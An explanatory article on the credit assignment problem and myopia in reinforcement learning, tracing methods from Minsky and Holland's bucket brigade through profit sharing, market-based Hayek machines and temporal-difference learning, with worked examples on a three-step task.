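# Credit assignment and myopia in multi-step reinforcement learning

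## What is credit assignment, and what does it mean for an agent to be myopic?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated warehouse. At each time step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that is very often zero. The action also helps determine the next state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one complete game. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward per episode.

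The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action contributed to a reward, which often comes much later. A chess program, for example, may make forty moves and receive only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, with no indication of which moves mattered. If the learning procedure handles this problem badly, the agent may come to prefer actions that bring immediate reward. People call such an agent myopic. They also use the word for training objectives and learning rules, but a myopic objective or rule does not always produce a myopic agent.

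A few quantities recur in all work on the problem, and Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

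At γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes, while at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Training usually aims for a policy that maximizes the expected return from the start of the episode.

A value function gives the return to expect from a given position if the agent carries on with its current policy. It comes in one form for states and another for actions:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

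q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen next. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's average behavior in that state.

### A three-step task

A three-step task gives a numerical example. At step 1, the agent chooses between GRAB, which gives an immediate reward of 1, and PREPARE, which gives 0. At step 2, the only action is WAIT. At step 3, the only action is COLLECT, which gives a reward of 5 if the agent chose PREPARE and 0 if it chose GRAB.

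| Choice at step 1 | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 (WAIT) | Reward at step 3 (COLLECT) | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PREPARE | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If an untrained agent picks GRAB and PREPARE equally often and γ = 1, the action values are 1 for GRAB and 5 for PREPARE. The value of the starting state is their average, 3, so the advantage is −2 for GRAB and +2 for PREPARE.

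The task has two versions with identical payoffs. In the visible version, the states at steps 2 and 3 show whether the agent prepared. In the hidden version, they look the same either way, so the task is partially observable. This changes the value of the state at step 2. In the visible version, the value is 5 if the agent prepared and 0 if it didn't. In the hidden version, the two cases can't be told apart, so they share a single value, which is 2.5 for the half-and-half agent. The difference matters for any learning rule that judges an early action by the value of the state it leads to, as temporal-difference learning does.

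### Minsky's problem

Minsky named the credit assignment problem and gave its classic statement in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He observed that a game of chess or checkers has a definite success criterion, but each win or loss depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and he asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

One crude way to assign credit is to split it equally. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive one-millionth of the credit. He thought this worked in special cases, where the things being reinforced are sufficiently independent of one another, and that the resulting machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. An equal split works in the three-step task, where PREPARE gets 5/3 and GRAB gets 1/3, so the agent learns to prefer PREPARE. Two thirds of the credit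 goes to WAIT and COLLECT, but this does no harm because the agent has no choice at those steps. A crude method of assigning credit therefore need not be myopic. Equal splitting does cause problems in long tasks, where a useful decision receives only a tiny share of a reward that also depended on thousands of others.

Minsky, following his contemporary Newell, favoured breaking the problem into parts. Newell doubted that "win, lose or draw" contained enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. A program with subgoals learns more from each game, because it can reinforce whatever achieved a subgoal without waiting for the final result.

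Minsky's example of failure concerns how credit is divided among the parts of a program, rather than delayed reward. Friedberg built a system that generated programs of 64 instructions at random, ran them, and strengthened individual instructions, each in its fixed location, whenever the whole program worked. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because the system rewarded instructions one by one, while a program works because of groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

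This question about parts is now called structural credit assignment, and the chess player's question about moments is called temporal credit assignment. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli, 2021) describes the structural problem as dividing credit for an action's outcome among the component structures, or internal decisions, that could have produced the action. The temporal problem is dividing credit for the outcomes of a whole sequence among the actions in it. The term "temporal credit assignment" was in use by 1984, when it appeared in the title of Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent built from a neural network faces both problems at once. When the 5 arrives at step 3, the learning algorithm has to connect it with the choice of PREPARE two steps earlier and identify the weights in the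 network that made PREPARE likely.

Some authors use "structural" credit assignment to mean dividing credit among a team of agents instead of among the parts of one agent. In Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, the standard example is robot soccer, where the learning algorithm must judge one player's contribution to a win. The paper also shows that a temporal problem can be converted into a structural one. Each state gets its own small learner, every learner fixes its action at the start of the episode, and the agent follows the action chosen for each state it reaches. Deciding which time step deserves the credit then becomes a matter of deciding which learner does. The conversion is useful for theory, but it doesn't make either problem easier.

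### Why credit has no agreed definition

Sixty years after Minsky posed the question of credit assignment, researchers have at least ten formulas for credit. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six recent paraphrases of his question and find that all of them are about how much past actions contributed to a later outcome. But researchers measure that contribution differently. Some use the action value, some use the advantage, and others use quantities that are computed by looking back from the outcome or are meant to separate skill from luck.

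The survey proposes a common template in which a credit function takes a context (usually the state), an action and a goal, and returns a measure of the action's influence on that goal. The credit assignment problem is then to learn such a function from limited experience. This template organizes the literature but leaves open which function to learn. The survey offers no definitive answer, but describes a trade-off. A measure of true causal influence would be reliable and would still hold when the task changes, but causes are very hard to recover from observed associations. Action values are much easier to learn, but they record a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, and little beyond what the agent needs to choose well in the current task.

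An action's value is not the same as its influence on the outcome. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues show this with a small example in which the first action alone settles the outcome. After the right first move, every later action is optimal because all of them lead to the reward, but none contributes anything because any alternative would have done equally well. The three-step task has the same structure. Below are three of the survey's measures for an episode in which the half-and-half agent prepared, in the visible version with γ = 1.

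| Measure | PREPARE | WAIT | COLLECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advantage | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight advantage | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The action value is 5 at each of these steps, because the agent can expect a return of 5 from each one, so it doesn't show that only step 1 mattered. The advantage does show this, because it measures how much better an action is than the average in that state, and an action without alternatives can't be better than average. The hindsight advantage multiplies the actual return G, here 5, by 1 − π(a | s) / P(a | s, G), where P(a | s, G) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the return was G. PREPARE had a probability of one half beforehand and has a probability of 1 given the return of 5, so its hindsight advantage is 2.5. WAIT had a probability of 1 all along, so its hindsight advantage is 0.

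The advantage has a flaw as a measure of credit, though it looks like the best option. It compares an action with what the agent does anyway, so once the agent has learned to prepare every time, the value of the starting state rises to 5 and the advantage of PREPARE drops to 0, even though the choice still makes the difference between 5 and 1. This is sensible in a training signal, since there is nothing left to correct, but it makes the advantage a poor answer to Minsky's question about who deserves the credit.

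Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, agree that a precise definition of credit assignment "remains elusive". Theorists evaluate learning algorithms with standard measures such as regret, the total reward an algorithm forgoes while it learns, but Arumugam and Griffiths find no step in the usual analyses that deals specifically with credit assignment. They propose a measure for it called misallocation. For a given policy, it measures how many bits of information about the return each time step carries, then sums the distance between this profile and the optimal policy's profile over the course of training.

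The three-step task shows why this is difficult. The half-and-half agent's return is 1 or 5 with equal probability, so it carries one bit of information, which the first action determines. In the visible version, the flag reveals the same bit again at steps 2 and 3, so adding up the steps would count it three times. Arumugam and Griffiths recognize this problem and use tools from information theory to divide the shared bits. Another problem seems to remain when the return never varies, because a constant return carries no information and every step scores zero. This applies both to an agent that always prepares and gets 5 every time, and to one that always grabs and gets 1 every time. The current definition therefore assigns the always-grabbing agent no misallocation, although that is exactly the agent a measure of credit assignment ought to catch. The measure may do better in tasks with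 more chance in them, and Arumugam and Griffiths call it a first take.

In the absence of a definition, most methods use recency as a stand-in for responsibility, according to Pignatelli and colleagues. The closer an action comes before the reward, the more credit it gets. Arumugam and Griffiths compare this to the fallacy of assuming that whatever came before an event caused it. They illustrate it with a test problem in which the agent decides at the first step whether to take an umbrella, goes through a long chain of steps where its actions don't matter, and at the end receives a reward or a penalty if it is raining. A longer chain adds more irrelevant actions, all of them more recent than the decision about the umbrella.

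### Myopia of the objective, the rule and the behaviour

It is tempting to conclude that a learner which leans on recency must end up short-sighted. Whether it does depends on what "short-sighted" describes.

A myopic objective counts only the immediate reward of each action, which is the same as setting γ = 0. An agent that learns to GRAB under this objective has made no mistake about credit, because GRAB gives an immediate reward of 1 and PREPARE gives 0. An agent with a myopic objective can also learn to PREPARE. Suppose a supervisor who knows about the later reward of 5 gives the agent an immediate reward of 2 for choosing PREPARE. The agent then prepares, even though it still pursues only its next reward, because the supervisor used foresight in setting that reward.

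Myopic credit assignment is a fault in the learning rule, and it can occur even when the objective does not discount future rewards. For example, with γ = 1, the designer's objective values PREPARE five times as highly as GRAB. But if the rule strengthens only the action taken when a reward arrives, GRAB gets credit for its reward of 1, while the reward of 5 is credited to COLLECT, which the agent would have taken anyway. PREPARE gets no credit, however often the agent tries it, so the agent drifts towards GRAB. Changing the discount factor would not help, because this rule uses only the current reward.

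Myopic behaviour means choosing a smaller early reward over a larger later one that the agent could have had. It can have a cause other than the objective or the learning rule. For example, an agent may start out choosing GRAB almost every time, even with a full-return objective and a learning rule that would credit PREPARE correctly. If it never chooses PREPARE during training, it never receives the reward of 5, so the rule has no such reward to credit to PREPARE. The agent keeps choosing GRAB because of a lack of exploration, which is trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know.

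The last two agents look alike from the outside but need quite different fixes. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest a way to tell them apart. If the agent's experience contains enough successful episodes and it still fails to learn from them, the problem is credit assignment rather than exploration. They call the question of how many successes are enough a fundamental open one, and note that several widely used algorithms struggle to learn from a small set of isolated successes.

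## What happens if only the component active at reward time gets the credit?

A rule that strengthens only what is active when a reward arrives teaches the agent to grab in the three-step task. To see what this result depends on, suppose that each action belongs to a separate component with a number attached, its strength S, and that the agent picks the stronger component wherever it has a choice. Each time a component acts, the rule moves its strength part of the way towards the reward r at that same step:

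S ← S + b(r − S)

Here b is a step size between 0 and 1. GRAB's strength settles at 1, while PREPARE and WAIT stay at 0. COLLECT settles at 5 in the visible version, where a separate component can handle the prepared state. Giving PREPARE a high starting strength only delays the result, because every trial reduces that strength by the fraction b.

This outcome depends on the task as well as the rule. The reward for preparing has to come late, since PREPARE would get the 5 if it arrived at step 1. GRAB also needs its reward of 1. Without it, both opening moves would be valued at 0, and the agent would choose between them at random because it hadn't learned which was better, rather than short-sightedly preferring GRAB.

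For this rule to fail, the early and late decisions must also belong to different components. Suppose instead that the agent has two modules and picks one of them for the whole episode. One module prepares, waits and collects, while the other grabs and then takes the same later actions. The first module is still active when the reward of 5 arrives, so it averages 5/3 per step against 1/3 for the other, and the agent learns to prepare under the same rule that failed before. Most neural networks use the same weights at every step, so they fit neither case neatly.

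The last condition is that no mechanism passes credit back from COLLECT to the components that acted before it. The bucket brigade, the best-known early remedy for myopic credit assignment, removes this condition.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, devised the bucket brigade for his classifier systems. A classifier system is a population of if-then rules, called classifiers, that share a list of messages. Some messages describe the environment and others come from rules. When messages on the list match a rule's conditions, the rule can fire and post its own message, which may trigger an action or other rules.

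Holland, in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), describes each rule as a middleman in an economy. The vocabulary is only a metaphor, since a bid is a fixed fraction of a rule's strength and involves no judgement. Each time step goes as follows:

1. Every rule whose conditions match makes a bid equal to its strength, times its specificity (how many details its conditions pin down), times a small constant such as 1/8.
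2. The highest bidders fire and post their messages.
3. Each winner's strength drops by the amount of its bid. The rules whose messages set it up divide that amount equally.
4. If the environment gives a reward at this step, all the rules then active share it equally.

The system keeps no record of the episode. A rule that fired early gains from a late reward only because the rules after it have become stronger and so pass more credit back.

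Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, reduced this scheme to one rule per step, with every bid a fraction b of the rule's strength and the reward scaled by the same fraction. When rule j fires straight after rule i, the strength of rule i changes by

Sᵢ ← Sᵢ + b(Sⱼ − Sᵢ)

This is the simple rule with the strength of the next rule in place of the reward, except that the last rule in the chain still receives the actual reward. The table below applies this update to the visible three-step task, with b = 1/2, all strengths starting at 0, and an agent that prepares in every episode.

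| After episode | PREPARE | WAIT | COLLECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 4.73 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

In the first episode COLLECT has no strength, so it bids nothing and gains half of the reward of 5. In the second it bids half of its 2.5, and that 1.25 goes to WAIT. In the third, WAIT bids half of its 1.25, and PREPARE receives its first credit. One episode later PREPARE has overtaken GRAB, whose strength is at most 1. All three rules end up with a strength of 5, where each receives exactly as much as it bids. Grefenstette proved that in any chain where only the last rule earns a reward, every rule has the same strength at equilibrium.

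The table describes an agent that keeps preparing. An agent that always followed the highest bidder would switch to GRAB as soon as GRAB had any strength, and would never run the other chain. The bucket brigade passes credit back, but it needs a separate source of exploration.

### Long chains

Credit moves back one rule per repetition, so Holland estimated that it would take about n repetitions to reach a rule that acted n steps before the reward. Only a trace of credit arrives at that point, and a useful amount takes longer. With b = 0.1, the value Grefenstette used in his first test, PREPARE takes 16 episodes to overtake GRAB, and the first rule in a chain of 100 takes about 1,000 episodes to reach half its final strength.

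Holland called this objection misleading, because some rules can bridge a long sequence. His example is a plan for going home. The detailed steps vary with where the car is and which errands need doing, but a general "going home" rule can stay active from the start of the plan until arrival, so it gains strength directly from the reward. The next time the plan begins, it passes some of that strength to the rule that started it, so the opening decision gets credit on the second run, however long the journey is.

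A bridging rule is active at both the start and the end of the delay, much like the module that prepares, waits and collects. This works only if the system has such a rule, and finding one is a separate learning problem. Grefenstette noted that classifier systems in earlier experiments had struggled with chains of about eight steps unless the experimenter added specially designed bridging rules.

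### Paying every rule in the episode

A simpler answer to slow passage is to wait for the reward and then pay everyone. Grefenstette called his version the profit-sharing plan and adapted it from a scheme that Holland and Reitman had published in 1978. At the end of an episode with reward R, every rule that fired has its strength updated by

S ← S + b(R − S)

With b = 1/2, PREPARE rises from 0 to 2.5 after a single episode. The plan gives WAIT and COLLECT just as much credit, but as with Minsky's equal split, this does no harm where the agent has no choice.

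Grefenstette found a bigger difference than speed. His first test was a ten-state problem that he likened to the end of a game of Othello. From one starting position, one move led to a big win worth 1,000. From the other, the agent could take a route to a narrow win worth 300 or a route on which the same move led to a loss worth 0. A single rule covered the move in both places. He ran each method for 1,000 episodes.

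The bucket brigade gave the rule leading towards the loss a strength of 644, and the rule leading towards the narrow win only 300. The shared rule had become strong through its wins on the other route, and it passed a large bid back to whichever rule preceded it, including the one leading towards the loss. Under profit sharing, that rule's strength fell to 4. The average reward was 526 for the bucket brigade and 628 for profit sharing, out of a possible 650.

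The hidden version of the three-step task sets the same trap. WAIT and COLLECT look the same whether or not the agent prepared, so the WAIT rule pays the same bid after either opening move. GRAB gets that bid plus its own reward of 1, and so stays ahead of PREPARE by 1 however often the agent prepares. These are the strengths towards which each method tends for an agent that chooses GRAB and PREPARE equally often:

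| Method | GRAB, visible | PREPARE, visible | GRAB, hidden | PREPARE, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only the active component | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bucket brigade | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Profit sharing | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Passing credit back does not by itself eliminate myopia. The bucket brigade credits a rule for reaching a situation in which a strong rule can fire, but this is a good guide only if the strong rule will lead to reward from that situation.

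Grefenstette's larger test had 288 states in a grid, eight decisions per episode, and rewards from 0 to 1,000 that depended heavily on the early moves. This time the systems also had to discover their rules, using a genetic algorithm, which copies and recombines the more successful ones. Averaged over five runs, profit sharing earned 632, the bucket brigade 468 and random moves 250. Grefenstette reported similar results on other state spaces but did not consider the comparison conclusive, because the results depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune.

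A system that evolved whole lists of rules, without scoring individual rules, earned 724 and beat both methods. The best system, which earned 943, also evolved whole lists but used both kinds of strength. It chose its moves by profit sharing and used the bucket brigade to find rules that belonged together, since rules in the same chain drift towards equal strengths. It then placed those rules side by side so that they would be inherited as a group. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts how the field split over this issue, with one camp assigning credit to individual rules and the other judging each set of rules as a whole.

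Profit sharing has drawbacks too. The system must remember which rules fired, and the method assumes a single chain of rules at a time, whereas Holland wanted many rules to fire in parallel. The credit each rule receives also depends on where an episode ends. In Grefenstette's version, any reward from the environment ends the episode. If the three-step task gave a small reward of 0.1 for WAIT after PREPARE, PREPARE would share in the 0.1 but get no credit from the 5, and the agent would go back to grabbing. Researchers also tried combining the two approaches. Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, got better results on simple mazes by combining the bucket brigade with backwards averaging and a method of chunking rules together, though they described their experiments as limited.

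### Parasites and the Hayek machine

A parasite is a rule that collects payments without contributing anything. Holland considered a rule that posts the message a later rule is waiting for but doesn't bring about the situation in which the later rule can act. He argued that this parasite would go broke, because the later rule would often fail to fire and the parasite would have paid its own bid without being paid in return. He set aside the harder case, in which the parasite fires alongside a rule that does bring about the situation. The later rule then fires as usual, and its bid is split between the parasite and the useful rule.

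In the three-step task, a parasitic rule that always fired with PREPARE would take half of the credit WAIT passes back, so PREPARE's strength would settle at 2.5 instead of 5. If four such rules fired with PREPARE and none with GRAB, PREPARE's strength would drop to 1, equal to GRAB's. A fifth would push PREPARE below GRAB and make the agent myopic again.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attributed the problem to missing property rights. When many rules are active at once and share the reward, a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does damage. They compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. In their alternative, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, everything of value must have an owner,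 trades must be voluntary, and money must be conserved, so that whatever one module pays, another receives. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's economy could create money out of nothing, and say that Schmidhuber had already required conservation in a 1987 system.

The Hayek machine meets these conditions by auctioning the whole world. Each module is a small program that produces a bid, and the highest bidder becomes the sole owner. It pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that follows, and then receives the next winner's bid. In the visible three-step task, a module that grabs can't profitably bid more than 1 for the opening position, because the world it then owns offers no further reward. A module that prepares can sell the world for up to 5, so it can outbid the grabber and still make a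 profit. A parasite can't share in the sale without first buying the world. If it then does nothing useful, it can't expect to sell for more than it paid, and a small tax on computation makes it lose money.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on a puzzle in which the learner must copy a stack of colored blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks, with a reward only at the end. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block goals, using hundreds of modules in sequence. Other methods handled at most eight blocks. The system's success depended partly on a hand-written function that counted the blocks already correct, and without it the system reached about 50 blocks.

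Baum and Durdanovic's experiments with broken economic rules are better evidence about credit. When the system could create money, the modules that prospered exploited this loophole without solving hard problems. When they chose auction winners at random in proportion to their bids, as some classifier systems did, the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks.

When Kwee and his colleagues rebuilt a later Hayek machine in 2001, they struggled to repeat the results and found that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art". Their version typically reached stacks of five blocks and stopped improving. They had more success with a small maze in which two positions looked identical but required opposite moves. With one bit of memory, the machine learned after about 1,000 attempts to set the bit beforehand to tell the positions apart. The hidden three-step task needs a similar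 use of memory. Property rights alone don't solve it, because a buyer who can't tell a prepared world from an unprepared one will pay the same for both.

The idea has recently returned, with language models in place of small programs. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built populations of modules from a single frozen language model, giving each module its own prompt. The modules bid for control, each winner pays the previous winner, and new modules replace bankrupt ones. Every new module bids just above its rivals the first time it is eligible, which guarantees it a trial and provides the exploration that the original bucket brigade lacked.

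On a set of mathematics problems, one such population averaged 43.9%, worse than the 51.9% the same model scored alone, though its best run reached 57.0%. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auctions lowered this to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaces failed modules lowered it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit there seems to come from discarding and rewriting prompts, and neither test isolates the effect of passing payments backwards.

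### From bids to value estimates

A bid in these systems is in effect a forecast of reward. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum described how the market price of a module comes to estimate the future reward from using it. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Baum with observing that a module's best bid equals the optimal action value, which is the expected return from an action if the agent makes the best choices from then on.

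Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates that quantity directly. As Drugowitsch and Barry (2005), in *XCS with Eligibility Traces*, write it, the update after taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where β is a step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Grefenstette's form of the bucket brigade becomes the same update if each rule covers a single action in a single state, the highest bidder always wins, and γ = 1. The next rule's strength is then the maximum over the available actions. *Classifier Systems*, a section of a survey of reinforcement learning by Kaelbling and colleagues, notes the close resemblance and points to a comparative study by Dorigo.

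The correspondence breaks down when rules cover several states at once, as the shared rule did in Grefenstette's Othello example. Competition also makes the economic version harder to analyze. Sutton proved in 1988 that temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, converges on correct predictions under certain conditions, but *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* points out that his proof doesn't cover modules competing for control. A later result does cover them, but for a different auction, which Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and there is an equilibrium in which no module can gain by changing its bid alone and the whole system follows the best possible policy.

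Later classifier systems largely dropped the economy but kept the forecasts. XCS, the most widely used, updates its rules much as Q-learning does. It still moves credit back only one step per update, and Drugowitsch and Barry report that it struggled to learn correct predictions in environments with long chains of actions.

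## How does temporal-difference learning carry credit back from a reward?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses forecasts as the bucket brigade does, but without the simulated economy. After every step, the learning rule compares the agent's estimates of return from before and after the step, and moves the earlier estimate towards the later one. An action that leads to a state with a high estimated value therefore gets credit immediately, even if the reward is still many steps away. Sutton (1988) gave the first general analysis of such methods in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, and counted Holland's bucket brigade among the earlier systems that used one.

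### Learning a forecast from the next forecast

Sutton's example is a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecast is a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 75%. The conventional method is to wait until Saturday and then correct all the week's forecasts towards what happened. A TD method raises the prediction for days like Monday towards 75% on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday.

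Suppose each correction moves a prediction halfway to its target. The TD method moves Monday's 50% to 62.5%. The conventional method moves it to 75% if it rains and to 25% if it doesn't. If Tuesday's 75% was accurate, the conventional method's result, weighted by the chance of rain, also averages 62.5%, so both methods make the same correction on average. The TD method makes it four days earlier, and its correction doesn't depend on whether it rains that Saturday.

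Bootstrapping means updating one estimate towards another instead of towards the actual outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as trading variance for bias. The target depends on only one random reward and one random change of state, so it varies little, but it includes any error in the current estimate. If Tuesday's forecast was badly wrong, updating Monday's forecast towards it makes Monday's worse. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

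Sutton gave a second example to show why the trade is often a good one. A player knows from long experience that a certain board position loses 90% of the time. A new position then leads to this bad one, and the player wins anyway. A method that learns from final results would give the new position full credit for the win. A TD method would rate it as another bad position, which is closer to the truth, because the player won by luck after reaching the bad position.

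Bootstrapping needs a real reward or outcome somewhere, because estimates that are corrected only against one another can become inaccurate. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, the earliest known use of a TD method, adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but it never corrected its evaluation of the last position against the result of the game. An evaluation function that gave every position the same score would have satisfied this rule. Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play, and Sutton suggested that it may have been drifting towards useless functions of this kind.

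### The one-step update

The update follows from the definition of the return. The return from step t is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next one:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides over everything that might happen gives a relation between the true values of successive states:

v(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁)]

The agent doesn't know v, but it has a current estimate V, and each step it takes supplies one sample of the reward and the next state. That makes rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) a usable target for V(sₜ). The difference between the target and the current estimate is the TD error, written δ:

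δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

One-step TD learning, also called TD(0), moves the estimate part of the way towards the target:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

α is the learning rate, a step size like b in the bucket brigade. The value at the end of the episode is fixed at 0.

A textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrates the formula with a drive home, where the "rewards" are the minutes that pass. On leaving the office, the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car in the rain and expects the rest of the trip to take 35 minutes. The target for the first forecast is 5 + 35 = 40, and the TD error is 10. With α = 1/2, the forecast for leaving the office rises to 35 before the drive begins.

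The trip actually takes 43 minutes, 13 more than the first forecast. This total error equals the sum of the TD errors along the way: 10 for the rain, −5 for a clear highway, 5 for a slow truck and 3 at the end. The same holds for any episode, provided that the estimates don't change while it is running:

Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The equation can be proved by adding and subtracting γV(sₜ₊₁) on the left, which leaves δₜ plus γ times the same expression one step later, and repeating this to the end of the episode. A method that waits for the outcome corrects the first forecast by the whole sum. One-step TD uses only the first term, so the delay behind the truck corrects only the forecast made just before the truck appeared. Later errors affect the first forecast only on later trips, after they have changed the estimates in between.

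### Sarsa and Q-learning

State values alone don't tell an agent what to do unless it can predict where each action leads. Two standard algorithms therefore learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Sarsa updates it by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. The name spells out the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′. The Q-learning update differs only in replacing Q(s′, a′) with max Q(s′, a′), the highest value available in s′, whether or not the agent takes that action.

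Sarsa estimates the return from an action if the agent then follows its current policy, including any random actions it takes to explore. It is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns about the policy that produces the data. Q-learning instead estimates the return if the agent makes the best choices after that action. It is off-policy, because it can learn about the best policy from the actions of a worse one.

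Sarsa and Q-learning can value a delayed reward differently. In a longer version of the three-step task, the agent must choose correctly between two actions at each of 32 steps after PREPARE, and one wrong choice loses the reward of 5. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time chooses wrongly at 5% of the steps, so it gets the reward in about 19% of attempts. Sarsa values PREPARE at about 0.97, just below GRAB's 1, while Q-learning values it at 5. Sarsa's estimate is correct for an agent that keeps exploring at this rate. Preferring GRAB becomes a mistake only if the agent stops exploring and keeps the old estimates.

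### The visible task: myopia that wears off

In the original three-step task, the agent has only one action at steps 2 and 3, so Sarsa and Q-learning make identical updates. The table follows an agent that chooses PREPARE in each episode of the visible version, in which the later states show whether the agent prepared. Here γ = 1, α = 0.5 and every value starts at 0.

| Episode | TD error at PREPARE | TD error at WAIT | TD error at COLLECT | Values afterwards (PREPARE, WAIT, COLLECT) |
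|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0, 0, 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0, 1.25, 3.75 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625, 2.5, 4.375 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 1.56, 3.44, 4.69 |

The values match those of the bucket brigade because the two updates are the same here. The prediction error moves back one step per episode, from COLLECT to WAIT to PREPARE. In the third episode, PREPARE gets its first credit, two steps before that episode's reward arrives.

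In the fourth episode, PREPARE's estimated value passes 1, the highest GRAB's can reach. An agent that compared the two actions earlier would have favoured GRAB. One-step TD therefore makes the agent short-sighted temporarily, while its value estimates are still converging.

However, it wears off only as the agent tries PREPARE. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time chooses PREPARE in 5% of episodes while GRAB is ahead, so it needs about 80 episodes on average to make the four attempts. Setting the starting values high solves this problem. If every value starts at 5, the value of PREPARE stays at 5 while the value of GRAB falls below it after at most four tries. The agent then chooses PREPARE every time, without any random exploration. High starting values only delayed the failure of the rule that credits just the active component.

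The order of the updates also matters. Sutton pointed out that working backwards through a finished episode moves credit all the way to the start in one pass. In the three-step task, this raises the value of PREPARE to 0.625 after one episode and above that of GRAB after two. However, the agent must store the episode and wait for it to end, which gives up one of the main attractions of TD learning. Without this or a similar measure, credit moves across long delays as slowly as it did in the bucket brigade.

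### The hidden task: myopia that stays

In the hidden version, one-step TD falls into the same trap as the bucket brigade, because WAIT and COLLECT each have a single value whatever the opening move. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent chooses PREPARE. COLLECT pays 5 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, so its value tends towards 5p, and WAIT's value follows it. The opening actions then have these targets:

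PREPARE: 0 + 5p

GRAB: 1 + 5p

The 5p appears in both, and GRAB's own reward of 1 decides the comparison.

| Share of episodes with PREPARE | Estimated value of PREPARE | Estimated value of GRAB | True value of PREPARE | True value of GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5.75 | 5 | 1 |

With more training, the estimates settle more precisely, but GRAB stays ahead by 1. More exploration raises both values equally, and changing the discount factor changes the shared part of both targets by the same amount, so neither closes the gap. Preparing more often makes the error at GRAB worse. After the agent has prepared for a thousand episodes in a row, WAIT is worth almost 5, so the next time the agent tries GRAB, the target is almost 6. An agent that follows these estimates and explores 10% of the time ends up preparing in 5% of episodes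 and earns an average of 1.2 per episode. It would earn 4.8 if it prepared in 95%.

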